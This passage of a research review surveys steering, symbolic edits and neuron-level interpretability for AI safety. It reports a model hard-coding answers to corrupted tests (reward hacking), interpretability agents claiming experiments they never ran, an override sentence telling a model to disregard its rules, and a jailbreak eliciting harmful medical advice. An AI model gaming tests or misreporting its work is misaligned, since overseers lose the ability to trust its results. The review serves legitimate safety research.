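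The effects often ran mostly in one direction. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the "deceptive" subspace strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexually explicit requests, but deleting either of those subspaces had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests. The overlap between two subspaces helped identify which pairs could affect each other, but it didn't reliably predict how strongly. Large effects occurred mainly when the deleted directions were also close to those that carried the final choice between refusing and complying. Cosines alone therefore give only a rough estimate of side effects.

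These figures probably exaggerate how much editing one behaviour affects distinct ones. All five categories end in the same choice, whether to refuse, and the deleted subspaces still contained the signal for that choice, so it would be surprising if only one category had changed. The "deceptive" requests also ask for help with tasks such as phishing and scams, so they test whether a model will assist a deceiver rather than whether it lies. The study is strong evidence that this method can't control refusal one topic at a time, but weaker evidence that reducing sycophancy must affect honesty.

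One of its smaller experiments matters more for symbolic edits. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Sharma and colleagues varied the number of directions they deleted:

| Directions deleted | Effect on the edited category | Average effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The edit with one direction was the most selective but also the weakest. An edit can look precise just because it does less, so comparing side effects is fair only when the intended effects are equal.

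### Readable features against simple baselines

*AxBench* (2025) compares steering with one finer method, changing individual SAE features. It tests whether a method can make a model's answers express a chosen concept while staying fluent and following the user's instruction. Simple baselines beat SAEs at this.

That result now looks less decisive. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervision to select and label SAE features, and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. The earlier failure therefore seems to have been partly due to choosing the wrong features. A symbolic edit could fail in the same way if the researcher chose the wrong roles.

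Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *RealControlBench*, measuring whether steering still helps when a model has to complete a task, sometimes over many turns. They compared six ways of editing activations with a plain prompt and with no intervention. Four of the six add a direction computed from contrasting examples, using the average difference between them, the weights of a linear classifier, or one of two kinds of principal component (a direction along which the examples vary most). The fifth changes an SAE feature, and the sixth shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but reported SAE results only for Gemma.

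No method won throughout, but prompting was hard to beat. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Task | Prompting | Best edit to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a rule about the form of the answer | 90–96% | 28–39% |
| Choose correctly whether to use a tool, then follow up correctly | 21–45% | 4–27% |
| Complete a tool-use task over several turns | 1–10% | 1–11% |
| Judge whether an agent's next command is safe | 47–51% | 46–51% |

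Steering did slightly better than prompting on the multi-turn tasks for all three models, though success was rare with both. It also scored best at judging safety in two of the three models, but random guessing would score about 50% on that task.

Steering sometimes had large side effects. When the researchers steered Llama towards shorter reasoning, the strongest edit shortened the reasoning by 23% but lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%. A prompt shortened it by 30% and left accuracy at 47%. Steering improved some mathematics scores, but the gains didn't carry over consistently to new problem sets.

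None of the six methods was a symbolic edit, but one failure suggests where such an edit might help. One rule was to end every answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", and every activation edit failed at this on every model. An exact sentence consists of particular words in particular positions, which is hard to express as one fixed direction but easy to express with fillers and roles. However, a prompt can already get a model to follow this rule, so success here would justify studying symbolic edits further but not yet using them.

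### Steering a model away from reward hacking

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a behaviour that matters for alignment, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with tests corrupted so that the model could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding answers to the faulty tests. An honest model would submit a correct program and accept the failure. The model worked as an agent for up to 120 turns, and the researchers also gave it the uncorrupted tasks to see whether the edits damaged its ability.

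One steering vector came from the difference between activations on sentences where the model cheats and on sentences where it declines to. Another was trained by gradient descent to make honest sentences more likely and cheating ones less likely. Each vector could be added at every step of the model's reasoning or used as a cap.

A cap changes an activation only when it goes too far in the direction of cheating. With a threshold of 2, the cap reduces an activation of 10 along that direction to 2 and leaves an activation of 1 unchanged. That reduction of 8 would still shift a behaviour by 2.4 if the behaviour's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the cheating direction. Capping therefore makes spill-over less frequent, but doesn't make it smaller when it happens.

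The table gives a selection of the results, with 60 runs behind each percentage:

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the uncorrupted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Prompt with rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference vector, added | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Difference vector, strictest cap | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Trained vector, added | 0% | 92% | 82% |
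| Trained vector, capped | 2% | 75% | 63% |

Several edits nearly eliminated cheating without an obvious loss of ability. This is impressive for such long tasks, especially since the researchers built the vectors from only 24 runs. But the 90% confidence interval for the unedited model's success rate is 65% to 83%, so most of the differences in the last column could be noise. With so few test runs, a real drop of ten percentage points would usually go unnoticed.

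Capping a vector is more selective than adding it, but the results don't show that capping preserved more ability. Across the strengths that Meek and colleagues tried, the model solved 72% to 77% of tasks with the difference vector capped and 70% to 77% with it added. With the trained vector, the model did worse under capping than under adding. A cap is far simpler than a symbolic edit, so this isn't direct evidence against constituent surgery, but it shows that changing fewer activations doesn't necessarily protect a model's abilities.

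Steering had some side effects that the table doesn't show. The difference vector was mixed with a signal for being about to act, so steering away from cheating also pushed the model towards finishing its turn and submitting whatever it had. This may have increased the share of honest submissions. When the model wrote stories in which a character had something to lose by answering a question honestly, steering towards cheating made the characters lie more often, and steering away made them somewhat more honest.

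The edits also reduced cheating in 309 natural-language tasks from another dataset, although the researchers had to readjust the strength of the edits. The most effective vector, which they had retrained with more suitable honest sentences, cut cheating from 42% to 6% but raised the share of broken answers from 4% to 11%. The original difference vector cut cheating only to 28%, but it left 1% of answers broken.

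Prompting did about as well as steering on the programming tasks. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are more fragile, and found that one sentence telling the model to disregard its rules undid most of the prompt's benefit. The concern is reasonable, but they didn't try the sentence with the steering vectors, so it isn't clear how much better steering would have held up.

The success rate can also stay stable while some answers get better and others get worse. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compared answers to 512 problems with and without steering, and found that steering corrected some answers and spoiled others. Steering more often within each answer mainly increased the number of problems on which the model did worse. This could be a serious problem for agents, which may take hundreds of steps with the edit switched on.

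### The comparison that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment that compares constituent surgery with steering on the same safety-relevant behaviour. The nearest thing for DAS-based edits is by Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They asked Gemma-2-2B multiple-choice questions and tried to make it answer as though a different option were correct. A small learned controller turned each request into an edit within a few directions, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing those directions:

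| How the researchers chose the directions | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Trained together with the controller | 94.8% |
| Principal components | 83.9% |
| DAS | 81.7% |
| At random | 34.2% |

The DAS directions did slightly worse than principal components, which are found without considering cause and effect. Finding where a model stores a variable is evidently a different problem from finding the best place to change it. Muratore and Mathis got the best results by training for both at once. Their comparison measures how often an edit produces the requested answer, so it can't show which kind of edit disturbs other behaviour least.

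Precise edits can also fail, and an edit that rarely works isn't useful even if it has few side effects. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. Swapping the carry should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, this worked 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

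A fair experiment could use the reward-hacking tasks. Researchers would first need a symbolic account of the cheating, perhaps with one role for the standard the model is trying to meet and two possible fillers, the user's request and the tests. Constituent surgery would replace the tests with the user's request. Researchers would compare it with a prompt, an added vector, a cap, a DAS-based edit and a random edit of the same size. They would give each method the same examples and amount of tuning, and adjust its strength until cheating fell to the same level, say from 27% to 5%.

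The researchers would compare side effects only then, using tests that another team had kept secret until the edits were final. If they knew the tests earlier, they could subtract the directions for exactly the behaviours being tested. The tests should measure how well the model performs ordinary tasks, how often it refuses harmless requests, how honest it is in unrelated conversations and how well it resists jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) is a useful precedent for the jailbreak tests because it measured how steering towards traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness, affected the success of jailbreaks. The researchers should also count improved and worsened answers separately.

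The experiment would have to be much larger than existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 70% in success on ordinary tasks, it would need about 1,250 runs per method, or somewhat fewer if every method gets the same tasks. The runs in the reward-hacking study took about three hours each on one GPU, so each method would need up to 3,750 GPU hours. That is a lot of compute, but about as much as McCoy and colleagues used for their study of GPT-OSS-20b.

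Constituent surgery could be worth the extra work of defining roles if it reduced cheating as much as a cap did and caused clearly fewer changes elsewhere. If it did no better than a cap, its supporters would need another reason to prefer it, such as being able to predict its effects in advance.

### Does a diffuse trait call for a coarse edit?

A supporter of steering could reply that precision is the wrong goal for a trait like dishonesty. Suppose a model cheats on tests, flatters users and hides its mistakes through separate mechanisms that share one direction. A precise edit might stop only the cheating, whereas a steering vector could reduce all three, so the spill-over would be part of the benefit. The reward-hacking study offers some support for this, since a vector made from programming tasks also reduced cheating in ordinary language and made fictional characters more honest.

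But a diffuse trait may not have a shared direction. For example, the corrections for common misconceptions that Yu and colleagues measured often pointed against the average correction, so a fixed vector would push the model the wrong way on those questions. A single precise edit would probably do no better, because it would correct only the cases that used the mechanism it changed. Correcting such a trait would require several edits and a reliable way to choose between them.

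Even when a shared direction exists, useful abilities may depend on it. An honest model still needs to write about liars, play bluffing games and recognise when someone is trying to deceive its user. A developer might accept worse fiction in return for fewer lies, but would be much less willing to accept a model that is easier to fool. Researchers would therefore have to find out which abilities depend on the direction in each model before they could safely rely on a coarse edit.

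## What it would take to reach frontier models

Researchers have explained the smallest networks most completely, and their explanations of large models cover only narrow tasks. To edit deception in a frontier model, they would have to explain much broader behaviour in a much larger network. Computing costs are part of the difficulty, but researchers' time is currently the tighter limit because a person still has to decide what to look for.

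### Computing time and people's time

McCoy and colleagues used a little over 3,000 GPU hours for six narrow tasks in GPT-OSS-20b, or about 500 per task. At $3 per GPU hour, the total is roughly $9,000. A trillion-parameter model is 50 times as large, so if compute grew in proportion to model size, the same six tasks would take about 150,000 GPU hours and cost about $450,000. This is only a rough guess, but a company that trains frontier models could easily afford it.

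The role schemes are a bigger obstacle, because people wrote them by hand for each task. With more compute, researchers could add a seventh task, but if that task were negotiating with a supplier, nobody would know which roles to fit.

Decompilation has a scaling problem that more computing power can't solve. The unpruned program for finding the most frequent character grew roughly 66-fold with each added layer between the one-layer and four-layer networks. At that rate, the program for a 12-layer network, like the smallest GPT-2, would have more than 10²¹ lines before pruning. Researchers would need to find the pruned program without writing out the unpruned one first. Sparse training avoids this problem but costs too much at frontier size.

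All these methods also need the model's activations, which companies don't normally show to users. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, so engineers outside frontier laboratories can now do this. But they need access to the weights, which only the developer can grant for closed models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Either could bring Goodfire's methods to closed models, though outsiders might find it harder to check the results.

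### Finding roles that nobody has written down

A method that found roles automatically would remove most of the manual work. It could start with a set of unnamed roles, try different assignments of tokens to them, and keep the one that best reproduced the activations. This has worked in small recurrent networks, but language models raise further problems.

One obstacle is that learned roles have no names. Suppose the method assigns "polite" to role 7 in "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Role 7 could mean "adjective of the subject" or "second word", and this sentence fits both. Telling them apart takes a sentence like "Yesterday the polite economists stopped the tourists", where "polite" still describes the subject but is the third word. Someone has to think of such sentences.

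The formula also doesn't distinguish fillers from roles. Swapping them only reorders the numbers in the tensor product, and W can undo the reordering. This doesn't matter for grammar, because the prompt shows which items are words. For a lie, the researcher may know neither the fillers nor the roles, and the method might return a variable that mixes what the user believes with how friendly the user is.

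The test on unseen filler-role pairs would at least reject schemes that had only memorised combinations. The test can run automatically, so agents could try thousands of schemes. Deciding whether a role in a scheme that passes has anything to do with deception would be harder to automate.

### Explaining one token at a time

Anthropic's attribution graphs don't require roles. Each graph shows the internal steps that led a model to produce one token in response to one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) began by training a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features. People can label many of these features, and only about a hundred are active at each token. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model.

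The largest replacement model tested for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the tests excluded those where the original predicted the next token with very high confidence.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that close the gap between the replacement model and the original. If an MLP's output is 10 and the features add up to 7, the error term is 3. The corrected replacement model matches the original exactly, but it would do so even with useless features, because the error term is whatever the features miss. The graph can't show what an error term means or what caused it. The method also reuses the original model's attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues therefore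 check their graphs by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

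*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin", and the graph showed "Texas" as an intermediate step. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is very close to replacing a filler, and it required no hand-written role scheme.

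They also found that Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active before the line began, and changing them changed how the line ended. Planning ahead matters for deception, because a model that misleads someone strategically has to anticipate the effect of its words. But they found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined.

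The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. That is impressive for a commercial model, but much too little for an audit. Auditing an agent that writes 5,000 tokens would take 5,000 graphs, and the crucial step could lie in an error term. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, so it at least works outside the team that invented it.

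### Whether neurons were readable all along

The second network causes much of this trouble, since it is expensive to train and leaves errors. Researchers introduced such networks because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several groups now think the field gave up on neurons too early.

There is good reason to expect MLP neurons to be meaningful units, because each one passes its own value through a nonlinear function. Rotating the residual stream can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, but rotating the neurons' values would change the result. This design therefore favours aligning concepts with individual neurons.

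Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) by looking for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, and switching them off nearly eliminated it. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of SAE features.

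The researchers also repeated the Dallas example. An automatic search found 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

The 23 neurons are easy to explain, but they are only 9% of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by automating the interpretation. It groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and have similar effects on the output. One language model then describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's behaviour. A description scores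 higher when the predictions match the real behaviour more closely.

For eight groups from the state-capital questions, the average scores (1 would be a perfect correlation) were:

| What the description had to predict | Human descriptions | Automatic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens matter | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Effects on the output | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The system has an advantage on this measure because it keeps the best-scoring of several attempts, and a person still chooses the number of groups. But it was also applied to a jailbreak that made Llama give harmful medical advice, which is much closer to a safety problem than state capitals are. It found groups of neurons behind the jailbreak, and adjusting those groups changed the model's behaviour.

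Goodfire makes stronger claims for a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main MLP layers at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than any other. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

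Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and modern model designs, and argues that many apparently unrelated uses of a neuron grew out of one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

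Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. A separate study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports part of the claim. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts, adding the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

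These results matter for safety only if they hold on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The 95% figure also allows many false alarms when events are rare. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and its description is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, the description would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

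Practical tests have had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A list of what each neuron does would also be more like a dictionary than a grammar. It might supply the vocabulary that researchers now write by hand, but it wouldn't show how a model combines "user", "believes" and "tests passed" into a plan. The methods that have reached the largest models generally explain less of the computation:

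| Method | How far it has gone | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Decompilation | Small networks, including one with four layers | The whole algorithm for one task |
| DISCOVER with edits | 20 billion parameters | How the model stores its input in six tasks |
| Causal model of characters' beliefs | 405 billion parameters | How the model answers questions about short stories |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | Part of how the model chooses one token |
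| Neuron descriptions | Trillions of parameters | What individual neurons do |

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, is trying to do without human-readable explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of the plan. A computer would use a network's internal structure to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, and developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

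Random tests can easily miss rare failures, so ARC wants to calculate their rate from the weights instead. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 100 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.06. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a whole MLP with random weights more efficiently than sampling does.

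A trained network is harder to estimate than an untrained one because training creates structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires two internal signals to be on together, and each is on for one input in 1,000. The catastrophe rate is one in a million if the signals are independent, but one in 1,000 if training has linked them so that they always come on together. Winer hopes to detect such links as they form during training and pass them to the estimator as "advice", without anyone having to name the signals.

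The example also shows why checking each neuron separately isn't enough. Each signal could look harmless on its own, because the danger comes from the link between them. Winer argues that deception also depends on how components interact, and wants to break a model into simple pieces that can't work together to produce it.

This plan is further from frontier models than any of the methods in the table. ARC still needs estimators for many more kinds of network, tools for finding structure, and a way to describe real inputs, since messages to a chatbot don't follow a bell curve. The estimator must also stay accurate when training pushes the model to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

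Finally, the plan needs a precise mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their consequences. ARC's approach could remove the need to find readable roles, but someone would still have to define deception precisely enough for a computer to estimate how often a model deceives people.

### How much AI labour would help

AI could greatly reduce the human labor needed to label features. At five minutes per feature, one person would need 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years, to label the 30 million features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. AI agents could label them in parallel.

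Agents can also invent methods when they have a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI labour can speed up safety research when someone has already defined a way to score the problem.

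AI has been much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, about two standard errors above the 50% expected from random guessing. People would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, and two scored near chance while a third scored below it. If a project needed five correct choices in a row, it would succeed 27% of the time at 77% accuracy and 8% of the time at 60%.

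Symbolic analysis involves both kinds of work:

| Step | What a computer can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Find fillers and roles | Whether they predict activations for unseen combinations | Whether they matter for the behaviour of concern |
| Describe a neuron | Whether the description predicts when it fires | Whether the test texts include dangerous cases |
| Propose a causal model | Whether swaps have the predicted effects | Which mappings to allow |
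| Edit the model | Whether its behaviour changes as intended | Which side effects to look for |
| Remove deception | Whether a chosen deception score falls | Whether the score measures deception |

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* similarly predicts automated progress in interpretability where a computer can verify the results, but says there is no clear reason to expect the same for research on power-seeking, which lacks such a check.

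Automation could also make a flawed test more dangerous. If agents could choose any mapping and had to maximise swap accuracy, they would probably find the flexible mappings that make an untrained network appear to implement an algorithm. Strict limits on the mapping would help, but people would have to set them before the agents started.

AI agents that automate interpretability research can misreport even routine checks. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run experiments in which they disabled parts of a network, though their code showed they hadn't. The speaker's system, MechEvalAgent, looks for such problems by checking whether research followed its plan, rerunning the experiments and testing whether the findings extend to new cases. But it also uses AI agents, and the speaker says researchers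 don't yet have the tools to evaluate them.

### Why reasonable people would choose different budgets

Suppose that learning to edit deception in a frontier model would take today's researchers ten years, half of it on work that a computer can check and half on work that needs judgement. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the second half:

| Speed-up of checkable work | Speed-up of judgement | Total time |
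|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years |
| 10 times | None | 5.5 years |
| Unlimited | None | 5 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3 years |

Someone who expects extremely capable AI within three years, but doubts that AI will soon have good research judgement, should put most funding into steering, monitoring and training. Anthropic's preference for work that helps within 6 to 18 months makes sense on that view.

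Someone with the same timeline who expects AI judgement to improve quickly has a reason to spend more on symbolic methods now. The extra money would mostly be better spent on tests that are hard to game, such as models with known hidden rules, than on having people explain more circuits. Agents would then have a reliable target when they become good enough. With a timeline of 15 years, even the slowest case in the table leaves time to spare, and it is reasonable to pay people to understand small networks completely.

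Access to models matters as well. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chooses problems partly by comparative advantage, and a frontier laboratory's advantage is that it can read its own models' activations. University groups usually can't read those activations, so they might contribute more by working out how to find roles automatically in open models, where anyone can check the result.
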